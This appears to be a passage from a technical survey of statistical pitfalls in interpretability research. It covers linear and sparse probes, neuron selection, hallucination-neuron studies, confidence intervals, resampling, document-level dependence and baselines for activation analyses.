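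High probe accuracy shows that a weighted sum of the activations separates the classes on data like the training data, but not that the model uses this information. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) trained probes on pairs of simulated street scenes that differed in one respect, such as whether a pedestrian was present. In some cases the probe could read the concept from the model's activations, but the model still answered a question about it wrongly.

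Low probe accuracy doesn't show that the information is missing. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) trained a small transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, with a non-linear network as its final step. The model was right about 95% of the time, but a linear probe on the same activations was right only about 20% of the time. They argue that ordinary transformers have less freedom to encode information in a form that linear probes miss, because their attention and output layers read the residual stream linearly.

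### Scale and the weight penalty

Suppose a layer has two dimensions and the two classes are equally common. The small dimension is 0.1 when the concept is present and −0.1 when it is absent, so it separates the classes perfectly. The large dimension is 100 or −100, and its sign matches the class on 80% of examples. The table shows the probe that minimises L with λ = 0.05, before and after dividing each dimension by its standard deviation.

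| | Raw | Standardised |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the small dimension | 0.32 | 1.50 |
| Weight on the large dimension | 0.014 | 0.46 |
| Small dimension's effect on the score | ±0.03 | ±1.50 |
| Large dimension's effect on the score | ±1.37 | ±0.46 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 100% |

To change the score by 1, the probe needs a weight of 10 on the small dimension but only 0.01 on the large one. The penalty is therefore a million times higher for the small dimension, so the probe relies on the large one even though it is less informative.

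Rescaling can't change whether a line separates the classes, because dividing a dimension by some number and multiplying its weight by the same number leaves every score unchanged. Theodoridis and colleagues make this point in defence of standardising. Most of the earlier studies they cite did not standardise. With a weak enough penalty, the raw probe in the example would also reach 100%.

A mean-difference probe has the same bias, even without a penalty. Its weights are the difference between the two class averages, here 0.2 and 120, so its accuracy is also 80%. Multiplying this difference by the inverse covariance matrix, which is equivalent to linear discriminant analysis, corrects for scale.

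Standardising can fail when a dimension has spikes. If a dimension is 400 on one token in 1,000 and otherwise varies with a standard deviation of 1, its overall standard deviation is 12.7. Dividing by this shrinks the ordinary variation to 0.08, and a penalised probe will tend to ignore it. A measure of spread that disregards extremes, such as the interquartile range, would work for this dimension. But the interquartile range is zero for an SAE feature that fires on 1% of tokens, so it can't be used to rescale that feature.

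### Rare concepts and few examples

Accuracy is as uninformative for a probe on a rare concept as it is for a single unit. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) scored their probes by F1 instead. They also tried the phi coefficient, which they called the Matthews correlation coefficient, and got largely the same results.

They also used precision and recall to judge whether the selected neurons responded to something broader than the concept (low precision) or narrower (low recall), such as French nouns rather than French. Low precision could also mean that the neurons responded to several unrelated things. These judgements depend on the negative examples. If a probe for politicians is trained only on names, a feature for anything political can look like a feature for politicians. If the negatives are random tokens, so can a feature for people in general.

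Sometimes a researcher has thousands of negative examples but only a handful of positive ones, as when monitoring a model for rare misbehaviour. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested probes in this setting on spam detection with Gemma-2-9B and on honesty with Llama-3.3-70B. They compared training on all available negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty) with training on equal numbers of each class. Their linear and SAE probes weighted positives more heavily in the loss to compensate for the imbalance.

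With 1 to 10 positive examples, the extra negatives raised the AUROC of the five best probes by 0.045 on average for spam and 0.055 for honesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains were 0.000 and 0.007.

Adding negatives helps most when positives are few, which may be because it rules out dimensions that separate the classes by chance. With five positive and five negative examples, a dimension of pure noise has a 2 in 252 chance of separating them perfectly. Gemma-2-9B's vectors have 3,584 dimensions, so about 28 would do so if they were all independent noise. With five positives and 1,750 negatives, almost certainly none would.

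The advantage did not clearly carry over to new data. On text messages instead of emails, training with the extra negatives raised AUROC by 0.012 but lowered recall at a 1% false-alarm rate by 0.031. Doubling the positives with examples written by a language model helped roughly as much as doubling them with real ones, but using 10 or 20 times as many made the probes worse on average.

The word "reliable" in the title also depends on the test set, half of which was positive. If a probe catches 90% of positives and raises a false alarm on 1% of negatives, 99% of its alarms are correct on a balanced test. When only one input in 10,000 is positive, fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct. The study is good evidence that a few positive examples can be enough to rank inputs well, but not that the alarms would be trustworthy in deployment.

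### Combining the tokens of a text

A label often applies to a whole text, but each token has its own activations, so researchers usually reduce them to one vector. They take each dimension's average or maximum over the tokens, or use only the last token's activations.

The best choice depends on how long the signal lasts. Suppose a text has 100 tokens and a dimension's background is standard normal noise. A brief signal sets the dimension to 10 on one token, while a sustained signal adds 0.5 to every token. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing texts with the signal from texts without it.

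| | Average | Maximum | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief signal, random position | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Sustained signal | 1.00 | about 0.8 | 0.64 |

Averaging over tokens reduces the brief signal to 0.1, which is no larger than the noise in the average. Taking the maximum preserves the signal, but it works poorly for a dimension with a massive activation on the first token, because the maximum would be that activation in every text. Using the last token can work better than the table suggests if attention has carried the information forward.

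Averaging also discards information about location. Theodoridis and colleagues averaged activations over all the patches of an image, then repeated the analysis with separate averages for the left and right sides. Probes could read some spatial concepts, such as which way a pedestrian was facing, from the vision encoder only with the separate averages, and mainly at short distances. A probe may therefore fail on averaged activations because the averaging removed the information, even if the model represents it.

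### Choosing a few units to probe

A probe on a whole layer doesn't show which units carry the concept. A sparse probe uses only k of them, but there are too many possible subsets to try them all. Most methods instead score the units one at a time and keep the top k:

- Mean difference is fast but favours units with large values.
- Mutual information ignores scale, but depends on how the activations are binned.
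- The weights of an L1-penalised probe take the other units into account, but depend on scale and can be unstable.
- A Gaussian model fits a normal distribution to each class and adds whichever unit most improves its predictions.

Heavy tails can make the Gaussian model less accurate. Suppose a unit's activations have a mean of 3 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. A threshold of 1.5 classifies 93% of a balanced sample correctly. If one in 1,000 of the examples without the concept has an activation of 1,000, the fitted standard deviation for that class rises to 32. The model then assigns nearly everything between 0.4 and 5.6 to the positive class, and accuracy falls to 82%.

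Scoring units one at a time can also select several units that carry the same signal. Gurnee and colleagues added a method that finds the provably best set of k neurons when k is small. They applied it to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and probed for over 100 features of text, such as its language or parts of speech. To keep the search manageable, they first discarded all but the neurons with the largest mean differences. The chosen set is therefore optimal only among the remaining neurons, and this first step could discard a neuron with small but informative activations.

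Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, criticised the usual practice of evaluating a neuron ranking by training the same kind of probe that produced it. A good probe can perform well even when the ranking is poor, so they tested every ranking, including random and reversed ones, with both a linear and a Gaussian probe. Their 156 test cases covered grammatical attributes such as number and gender in nine languages, at three layers of a multilingual BERT.

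In almost half the cases, the proper rankings did best and the reversed ones worst, as expected. In the rest, one probe with a random or reversed ranking beat the other probe with its own best ranking. The Gaussian probe won some of these cases by memorising words. It lost others when few or none of the informative dimensions were normally distributed, sometimes doing worse than always guessing the most common label.

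The linear probe did better with the Gaussian ranking when it used few neurons, and with its own ranking when it used many. Ranking by mean difference did not excel in these tests. But when Antverg and Belinkov changed the values of the neurons each ranking selected, they found that the model used those chosen by mean difference more than those chosen by the other two rankings. The neurons that best predict an attribute are therefore not necessarily the ones the model relies on.

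### Hallucination neurons

Unstable selection matters most when researchers name the chosen neurons. *H-Neurons* (2025) reported that a tiny fraction of a model's neurons can be used to detect hallucinations (made-up answers) and also influences them. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the work with Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. They asked each question ten times, kept only those the model always got right or always got wrong, and trained an L1-penalised probe on all 348,160 neurons. The probe selected two to nine neurons, depending on the model and dataset.

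Detection worked. In Gemma 3 4B, the AUROC was 0.81 on general trivia, 0.97 on biomedical questions and 0.63 on web questions. But the neurons themselves were not stable:

| | Trivia | Biomedical | Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons selected | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Strongly correlated with an unselected neuron (absolute r above 0.7) | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Average IoU between selections from resampled data | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
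| Share also ranked at the top by an L2 probe | 10% | 25% | 0% |

The trivia column comes from a separate run, which selected ten neurons instead of nine. For sets of ten, an IoU of 0.47 means two selections share about six neurons.

L1 and L2 penalties treat correlated neurons differently. If two neurons are identical, the L1 penalty is the same whether one has a weight of 1 or each has a weight of ½, so tiny differences in the data determine which one keeps a nonzero weight. The L2 penalty is half as large when the weight is split evenly. With ten identical neurons, L2 gives each a tenth of the weight, and all ten could rank below a weaker neuron that has no duplicates. The low overlap therefore shows that the selection isn't unique, but not that the L2 ranking is correct.

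The correlation test also needs a baseline of randomly chosen neurons. With nearly 350,000 candidates, a random neuron might also have a partner correlated above 0.7, especially since one shared extreme value can produce a high r. The resampling results are more convincing because they measure the instability directly.

Results across datasets also suggest that many neurons carry the same signal. The probe trained on web questions had an AUROC of 0.81 on biomedical questions, although no neuron was selected for both datasets.

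The evidence that these neurons influence the answers is weaker. Setting the nine trivia neurons to zero lowered the model's accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%. Cavus and colleagues found this drop statistically significant, but their test compared the altered model with the unaltered one. Setting random neurons from the same layers to zero lowered accuracy to 48.2%, so more than half of the drop may have nothing to do with hallucination. Doubling the trivia neurons' activations also lowered accuracy slightly, to 49.0%.

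### Probing without the dominant direction

If a probe favours large-scale directions, it should rely on PC1 most. Delisle and Tan tested the effect of PC1 on four tasks: two on review sentiment, one on news topics and one on emotions. They averaged each text's activations over its first 64 tokens and trained probes on the full vector, on the vector without PC1, and on PC1 alone. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent for five of their eight models.

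| Model | Full vector | PC1 removed | PC1 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 80.02 | 80.04 | 38.19 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 83.89 | 83.87 | 38.71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.41 | 86.40 | 38.38 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 86.20 | 86.27 | 38.72 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 86.40 | 86.57 | 39.75 |

Removing PC1 changed accuracy by less than 0.2 points in every model. Guessing would average about 35% if all classes were equally common, so PC1 alone is barely informative about these tasks. Averaging may contribute to this because it turns a spike on the first token into a constant divided by the number of tokens, so PC1 may mostly reflect the length of short texts.

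The result shows that a dominant direction need not harm a probe. Delisle and Tan chose the penalty by cross-validation and standardised the inputs at least for their SAE probes, which reduces the bias in the two-dimensional example. A dominant direction could have a larger effect on an unscaled probe with a fixed, strong penalty.

The comparison of ways to combine tokens covers only probes on SAE features. With 20 features, averaging over tokens gave 74–81% accuracy and using the last token gave 56–72%, as expected for topics and sentiments that run through a whole text. Training the SAE without PC1 changed accuracy by less than a percentage point when tokens were averaged. With the last token, it raised accuracy from 55.9% to 61.8% in Pythia-160M and from 67.7% to 69.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B, and changed accuracy in the other six models by less than a point.

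Whitening the activations before training an SAE goes further than removing PC1, because it gives every direction equal variance. Whitening is another reversible rescaling, so it can't change separability for a probe on raw activations, but it does change which errors matter most when training an SAE, and therefore which features the SAE learns. Delisle and Tan report that Saraswatula and Klindt (2025) found whitening improved sparse probing with both ReLU and TopK SAEs, although it made reconstruction worse. An SAE with a higher FVU can therefore have features that are more useful for a probe.

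### New combinations of features

A probe can classify its training data perfectly and still compute something other than the concept. Suppose a model represents three features in two dimensions, with directions at 0°, 120° and 240°. Two features are active at a time, with varying positive strengths. The training data contains features 1 and 2 together, and features 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3. The label is whether feature 1 is active.

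The only line that separates the training classes runs along feature 2's direction, so the probe's weights point to 30°. Its score rises by 0.87 for each unit of feature 1, falls by 0.87 for each unit of feature 3, and doesn't change with feature 2. The score is therefore proportional to feature 1 minus feature 3. When these two features occur together, which never happened in training, the probe misses feature 1 whenever feature 3 is stronger.

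No other linear probe would work on all three pairs, because vectors that contain feature 1 cover 240° of the plane and one side of a straight line covers only 180°. Each vector still determines which two features produced it, because it lies between exactly two of the feature directions. Recovering those features requires a non-linear method that assumes few features are active.

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, studied this problem with 50 to 10,000 synthetic features. In training, the feature to be predicted occurred only alongside one half of the others, and in the test only alongside the other half. They compared linear probes and SAEs with sparse coding, which searches separately for each vector's code h:

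minimise ½‖y − Wh‖² + λ Σ|hⱼ|

Here y is the activation vector and the columns of W are the feature directions. An SAE instead learns a single encoder for all inputs.

Given the true directions, sparse coding was about 97% accurate on the new combinations at every size. When it had to learn the directions, it reached 92% with up to 500 features, compared with 83% for the linear probe, but fell behind the probe at larger sizes. SAEs had no consistent advantage over the probe at any size.

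The main obstacle was the SAEs' learned directions. Keeping them but replacing the encoder with sparse coding barely helped. TopK was a partial exception, as in Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic tests. With 100 features, TopK's directions had a cosine similarity of 0.93 to the true ones, but with 5,000 features neither TopK nor sparse coding found the true directions.

With many features, the linear probe had an AUROC of about 0.93 on new combinations, but its estimates of the individual features had an average Pearson correlation of only 0.07 with the true values. Barin-Pacela and colleagues take this as a sign that success on one label can hide a failure to recover the features. But both figures could describe the same moderately noisy estimates. With 10 of 10,000 features active, each is present in 0.1% of vectors, and for a concept that rare, a detector with normal noise and an AUROC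 of 0.93 has a Pearson correlation of about 0.07.

The tests on real models used eight text-classification datasets. Average accuracy in per cent was:

| Model | Sparse coding | SAE | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 92.38 | 92.21 | 92.21 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 95.79 | 94.63 | 95.62 |

In Gemma, sparse coding beat the SAE on all eight datasets and the linear probe on six. A corrigendum revised the presentation of the Gemma results, replacing standard deviations with standard errors, adding the missing errors for the linear probe and correcting the highlighting. It did not change the claims. (The caption for the Pythia results still describes them as Gemma's.)

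An advantage of 0.17 points is too small to justify abandoning linear probes. These datasets also contain no deliberately withheld combinations, so the failure that motivates the paper's title appears only in synthetic data. Barin-Pacela and colleagues say that no public benchmark tests for this failure on natural text.

The comparison of SAEs with linear probes is better supported. It is consistent with an earlier study by Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), which Saurez and colleagues also cite as finding that SAE features do not consistently outperform simple linear baselines. In Delisle and Tan's tests, probes on 100 SAE features were 1.0 to 4.2 points less accurate than probes on the full vector. A sparse probe may still be worth that loss if someone needs to inspect its features, but a linear probe on the raw activations is hard to improve on for detecting a known concept.

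## Sampling error with rare firing and dependent tokens

Most of the calculations so far have left out sampling error, which can be large even with millions of tokens. A feature that fires on one token in a million fires only about ten times in 10 million tokens, and all ten firings may come from one document.

### Co-firing by chance

If two features fire independently on a fraction p of N tokens, they should fire together on about Np² tokens. With 10 million tokens and p = 0.1%, the expected count is 10, and counts from 4 to 17 are normal. With p = 0.01%, the expected count is 0.1. About one in ten unrelated pairs would fire together at least once, and even a single joint firing is ten times the expected count.

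The last column of the table shows where 95% of estimates would fall for two features with a true IoU of 0.5, if tokens were independent.

| Firing rate | Firings in 10 million tokens | Chance co-firings | Estimated IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 10 | 0.49–0.51 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.47–0.53 |
| 0.001% | 100 | 0.001 | 0.42–0.58 |
| 0.0001% | 10 | 0.00001 | 0.23–0.77 |

Chance co-firing mainly distorts PMI. It barely affects IoU. If two features each fire 10,000 times and share ten of those firings by chance, their IoU is only 0.0005. However, IoU and correlation both become unstable when there are few firings.

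Searching many pairs makes coincidences more likely. Balcells and colleagues compared 6 billion pairs. If every feature fired independently on 0.01% of 10 million tokens, about a million of those pairs would fire together three or more times. Keeping the chance of even one false positive below 5% would require a threshold of 8 co-firings where 0.1 are expected, or 39 where 10 are expected. But 39 co-firings is an IoU of only 0.002, so two features can pass a very strict test and be almost unrelated.

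Balcells and colleagues checked whether 10 million tokens were enough. Between two middle layers, at least 96% of feature pairs fired together ten times or fewer in 2 million tokens, compared with 86% in 10 million. Using 100 million tokens changed the Pearson correlations by 0.00019 on average. However, this average is a poor measure of change in the pairs that matter. Each feature has 24,576 possible partners, so a change of 0.5 in every feature's correlation with its best match would add only 0.00002 to the average.

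With a BatchTopK SAE, co-firing counts can vary even on the same text. The SAE keeps the largest activations in a whole batch, so whether a feature fires on a token depends on the other tokens in the batch. *MetaSAEs* (2026) avoids this by giving each feature a fixed threshold that reproduces its usual firing rate.

### How many tokens each score uses

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derive error bounds for several scores. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most

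√(log(2/δ) / 2m)

where m is the effective sample size. For accuracy, m is the number of tokens. For precision it is the number of firings, for recall the number of tokens with the concept, and for IoU the number of tokens with either. For AUROC it is p(1−p) times the number of tokens, where p is the concept's frequency.

Keeping the error to at most 0.05 with 95% probability requires m = 738. If a concept occurs on 0.1% of tokens, estimating accuracy this precisely takes 738 tokens, but estimating recall or AUROC takes about 738,000.

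In a simulation with a concept this rare, precision and IoU had much smaller absolute errors than recall and AUROC, and Yan and colleagues suggest switching measures in such cases. But relative to its true value, precision has a larger error than recall. With 10,000 inputs, the typical error is about 0.006 for precision, a third of its true value of 0.018, and about 0.09 for recall, a tenth of its true value of 0.9.

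### Confidence intervals for Pearson's r

The usual 95% interval for r is tanh(artanh(r) ± 1.96/√(n − 3)). This assumes that the variance of r is about (1 − r²)²/n, which *Jackknife Empirical Likelihood Methods for Gini Correlations and their Equality Testing* (2018) gives as the formula for normal data. In general, the variance also depends on fourth-order moments. If X and Y are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1, the variance of r is about E[X²Y²]/n.

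For independent units, E[X²Y²] is 1, so the usual formula works in large samples even if the tails are heavy. But suppose two neurons are active on the same 1% of tokens, with equal strength and independent random signs, and are 0 elsewhere. Their true correlation is 0, but E[X²Y²] is 100. With 10,000 tokens, the usual standard error is 0.01 and the correct one is 0.1, because the neurons are active on only 100 tokens. Tests using the usual standard error would find a significant correlation at the 5% level in about 84% of samples.

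The interval is also too narrow for ordinary sparse features. If two features each fire with constant strength on 100 of 10,000 tokens, with 50 tokens in common, r is 0.495. The usual interval is 0.48 to 0.51, but a realistic one is about 0.41 to 0.58.

*Fisher transformation based Confidence Intervals of Correlations in Fixed- and Random-Effects Meta-Analysis* (2020) tested a similar normal-theory interval on lognormal data, which have a long right tail. With sample sizes of 20 to 100, the interval contained the true correlation only 53–80% of the time.

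### What the bootstrap can and cannot detect

The bootstrap estimates an interval without assuming a normal distribution. It draws n tokens with replacement from the sample of n, recalculates the statistic, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. This works well for the two features that share 50 firings, since 150 tokens contribute to the estimate.

Comparing the bootstrap interval with the usual one can also reveal a problem. *Better Ways to Improve Standards in Brain-Behavior Correlation Analysis* gives an example with 17 data points, outliers and an r of 0.49. The usual interval is 0.01 to 0.79, while the bootstrap interval is −0.19 to 0.87.

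The bootstrap works poorly when a few extreme values determine the estimate. In the earlier example of two unrelated units that both reach 1,000 on one of 10,000 tokens, r is 0.99. About 37% of resamples leave out that token and have an r near 0, while the rest have an r of at least 0.99. The interval therefore runs from about 0 to nearly 1. An interval this wide is a useful warning, but it doesn't show how large r is likely to be.

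If the sample contains no extreme tokens, the bootstrap interval does not reflect the problem. Suppose such tokens occur once in 20,000, which makes the true correlation 0.98. Then 61% of samples of 10,000 tokens contain none, and their bootstrap intervals are narrow and centred near 0. Similarly, if two features each fire ten times and never together, every resample has an IoU of 0, so the interval has no width. But even if the true IoU were 0.14, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no overlap in 20 tokens on which at least one of the features fires.

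*Scalable semiparametric inference for the means of heavy-tailed distributions* (2016) explains that when the variance is infinite, the bootstrap gives the wrong distribution for the mean even with unlimited data, because repeats of the largest value can dominate the resampled sums. A network's activations are finite, but a similar problem arises when a few values make up most of a sample's sum. This happens sooner for r than for a mean because r depends on squares and products.

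*Bootstrapping the Mean Vector* (2015) describes two remedies: drawing resamples much smaller than the original sample, or using an estimate that limits the influence of extreme values. Both have drawbacks for a rarely firing feature, because small resamples often contain no firings and limiting extreme values can remove the signal.

### Permutation tests and rank correlations

A permutation test shuffles one unit's activations across tokens and recalculates its correlation with the other unit, usually at least 1,000 times. This shows the range of correlations to expect from unrelated units with the same distributions, including their heavy tails. If the tokens are independent, the test is exact for the hypothesis that the two units are independent.

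A permutation test can fail as a test of zero correlation. In the random-sign example, shuffling moves the two neurons' firings onto different tokens, so the shuffled correlations vary by only 0.01 instead of 0.1. *A Robust Spearman Correlation Coefficient Permutation Test* describes a solution by DiCiccio and Romano, which divides r by an estimate of its standard error in both the original and the shuffled data. According to *Randomization Inference* (2024), the test then remains exact for independence and is approximately correct for zero correlation in large samples.

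Ranks are bounded, so rank correlations avoid the problem with fourth moments, but ties affect their standard errors. Pohle, Wermuth and Weiß (2025), in *Asymptotic Inference for Rank Correlations*, note that the standard tests assume continuous data, and derive confidence intervals that allow for ties and dependence over time.

The effect of ties depends on the version of Spearman's ρ. Suppose two independent units are exactly 0 on 99% of tokens. If ρ keeps its scaling for continuous data, its standard error is about 34 times smaller than the value used in the standard test. With 10,000 tokens, the test would detect only strong relationships. If ρ is instead computed as the correlation between mean ranks, the usual standard error is correct for independent units. Neither version solves the earlier problem of background noise dominating the ranks.

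### Tokens from the same document

These calculations treat tokens as independent, but activations on nearby tokens tend to be similar. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (Cagnetta and Acevedo, 2026) measured the average dot product between activation vectors at different distances apart in a text. In Gemma 2 9B, this average fell more slowly with distance in deeper layers. SAE features also persisted for longer in those layers, and removing the persistent ones reduced the dot products.

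Leaving a gap of a few tokens between samples is therefore not enough. *Priors in Time* (2025) reports that the preceding 500 tokens explain up to 80% of the variance in a token's activations. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) reports that after an SAE feature fires, later activation vectors stay partly aligned with its direction. This alignment faded more slowly in natural documents than in text assembled from unrelated sentences, and how long it lasted varied widely between features.

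In a demonstration on an online forum, a logistic regression classifier learned to identify which response a token came from using only that token's residual-stream vector. The data were over 10,000 vectors from one layer of R1-Qwen-1.5B, collected as it answered 50 questions. With tokens split at random between training and test sets, accuracy was over 90%, compared with about 2% for guessing. The author found this figure suspiciously high, but a different type of classifier still reached 65%.

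Survey statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) gives as

1 + ρ(n̄ − 1)

where n̄ is the average number of tokens per document and ρ is here the correlation between values from the same document. With 10,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each, a correlation of just 0.01 makes the design effect 11, so 10 million tokens are worth about 910,000 independent ones. A correlation of 0.1 reduces this to about 99,000.

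Clustering also makes co-firing counts far more variable. Suppose two unrelated features each fire on every token of ten randomly chosen documents out of these 10,000. The expected number of co-firings is still 10, but in 99% of cases the features share no document and never fire together, while in about 1% they share one and fire together 1,000 times. Under a test that assumed independent tokens, 1,000 co-firings would be overwhelming evidence of a relationship.

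The solution is to resample whole documents with all their tokens. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing model evaluations, does this for groups of related questions. Clustered standard errors are a faster alternative, but GYROval cites a rule of thumb that they need about 50 groups. With 11–20 groups, a nominal 5% test gives false positives 8–12% of the time. For a rare feature, the relevant count is the number of documents it fires in, which can be small even in a large dataset.

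### Cross-validation by document

Dependence between tokens can also inflate a probe's test accuracy. If every token of a response has the same label, such as whether the final answer was correct, the probe can predict the labels of test tokens from features that identify responses in the training set. Keeping all tokens of a response together in either the training set or the test set prevents this, although the probe may still learn features peculiar to the training responses.

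The size of the effect varies:

- *Little or no change.* *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) tested probes for errors in reasoning. Keeping all variants of a problem together changed AUROC by at most 0.003 in five models.
- *A moderate drop that hides a larger one.* In *Learning to Read Out* (2026), 37% of the positive test tokens had a variant of the same word in the training set. Grouping the variants lowered the median balanced accuracy in Pythia-160M only from 0.874 to 0.841, but one category fell to chance.
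- *An apparent signal in meaningless data.* *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) describes a control in which a probe should have found nothing, yet its AUROC was close to 1. Duplicate activation vectors had ended up in both training and test sets.

Leakage can even lower accuracy. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) used pairs of nearly identical examples with opposite labels. When a random split separated a pair, the probe tended to give the test example its partner's label, and accuracy was 0.244. Keeping each pair on the same side of the split raised accuracy to 0.56.

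### A baseline for each measure

A good baseline removes the relationship of interest and keeps everything else that could affect the score.

| Measure | Baseline | What to preserve |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation or mutual information between units | Shuffle one unit's activations | Order of tokens within each document |
| IoU, phi or PMI | Random firings | Number of firings, ideally in each document |
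| Probe accuracy, AUROC or Cohen's d | Shuffled labels | Groups of examples that share a label |
| Highest correlation with any unit in another model | Rotated activations | Lengths of vectors and angles between them |
| CKA | Shuffle the inputs of one layer | The activation vectors themselves |

A baseline can preserve token order by pairing one unit's activations on each document with the other unit's activations on a different document. Shuffling individual tokens would break up long runs of firing and make the baseline too narrow. For IoU, matching the firings within each document also controls for topic, since two features may fire together only because both are common in computer code.

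Rotation suits neuron matching, where Gurnee and colleagues used a similar baseline, but not CKA, which it leaves unchanged.

Researchers have to repeat any selection step on the shuffled data. If they choose the best of 10,000 features and then shuffle the labels for that feature alone, the baseline will be too low. *Learning to Read Out* compared its probes with shuffled labels and matched random sets of tokens. Late in training, 34 of 35 categories exceeded the 95th percentile of both baselines, but these baselines came from the original split, not the one that grouped variants of a word.

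Researchers can also use Heap and colleagues' baseline, a model with random weights, to test other interpretability methods. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging study in which standard analyses found apparent social emotions in a dead fish. It argues that probes, SAEs and even causal analyses can produce similarly plausible results for random networks, and that researchers should test findings against explicit alternatives.

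### Circuits and labels that change with the sample

Resampling can also test findings that aren't single numbers, such as a neuron's label. Yan and colleagues resampled an image dataset 100 times and labelled the neurons of a ResNet-50 on each resample. On average, a neuron's most common label appeared in 79% of resamples with Network Dissection and 67% with CLIP-Dissect, which uses an image-text model instead of human labels.

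Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, did the same for circuits in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. Circuits from different resamples had an average IoU of 0.56. When they calculated the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 on one prompt at a time, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. A common fast approximation increased this relative variation.

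They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the average IoU is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. Small circuits have more trouble meeting this threshold. Some of theirs had only seven connections, and two such circuits that differ in one connection have an IoU of 0.75.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) reports a much higher average IoU of 0.973 for a method that combines results from 1,000 randomly reduced datasets. But that figure is the overlap between runs with different random seeds on image classifiers, so it doesn't show how much the circuits would change with a new sample of data.

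### Oversampling rare firings

When only a few tokens can be labeled, a uniform sample wastes most of the labels on tokens where the feature doesn't fire and the concept is absent. Importance sampling draws informative inputs more often and uses weights to correct for the uneven sampling, as in Bricken and colleagues' weighted scores. An input with probability p in the full dataset and q in the sample gets weight p/q.

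In their study with human raters, Oikarinen and colleagues used this method to estimate Pearson correlations between neurons and concepts. They had an image-text model guess which images contained the concept, and sampled each image roughly in proportion to

|standardised activation × standardised guess|

plus a small constant, so that every image had some chance of selection. The product is large for images that activate the neuron and seem to contain the concept. It is also fairly large for images that seem to contain the concept but don't activate the neuron, and these reveal when an explanation is too broad.

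In simulations and with human raters, the method needed about one-thirtieth as many labels as uniform sampling to reach the same error. The test with human raters covered only five neurons, chosen for their clear concepts. Sampling by squared activation alone worked less well than the method but better than uniform sampling, so it is an option when a guess is hard to get.

The weights can also make estimates much noisier. Suppose a feature fires on 1,000 of a million tokens, and a researcher labels 100 firings and 100 silent tokens. Each labelled firing represents 10 tokens, and each labelled silent token represents 9,990. If 90 of the firings and none of the silent tokens contain the concept, the estimated recall is 1. If just one silent token contains it, the estimate falls to 0.08. Precision is 0.9 in both cases because it depends only on the firings. To estimate recall, the researcher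 should use most of the remaining labels on silent tokens, especially those that a lightweight model rates as likely to contain the concept.
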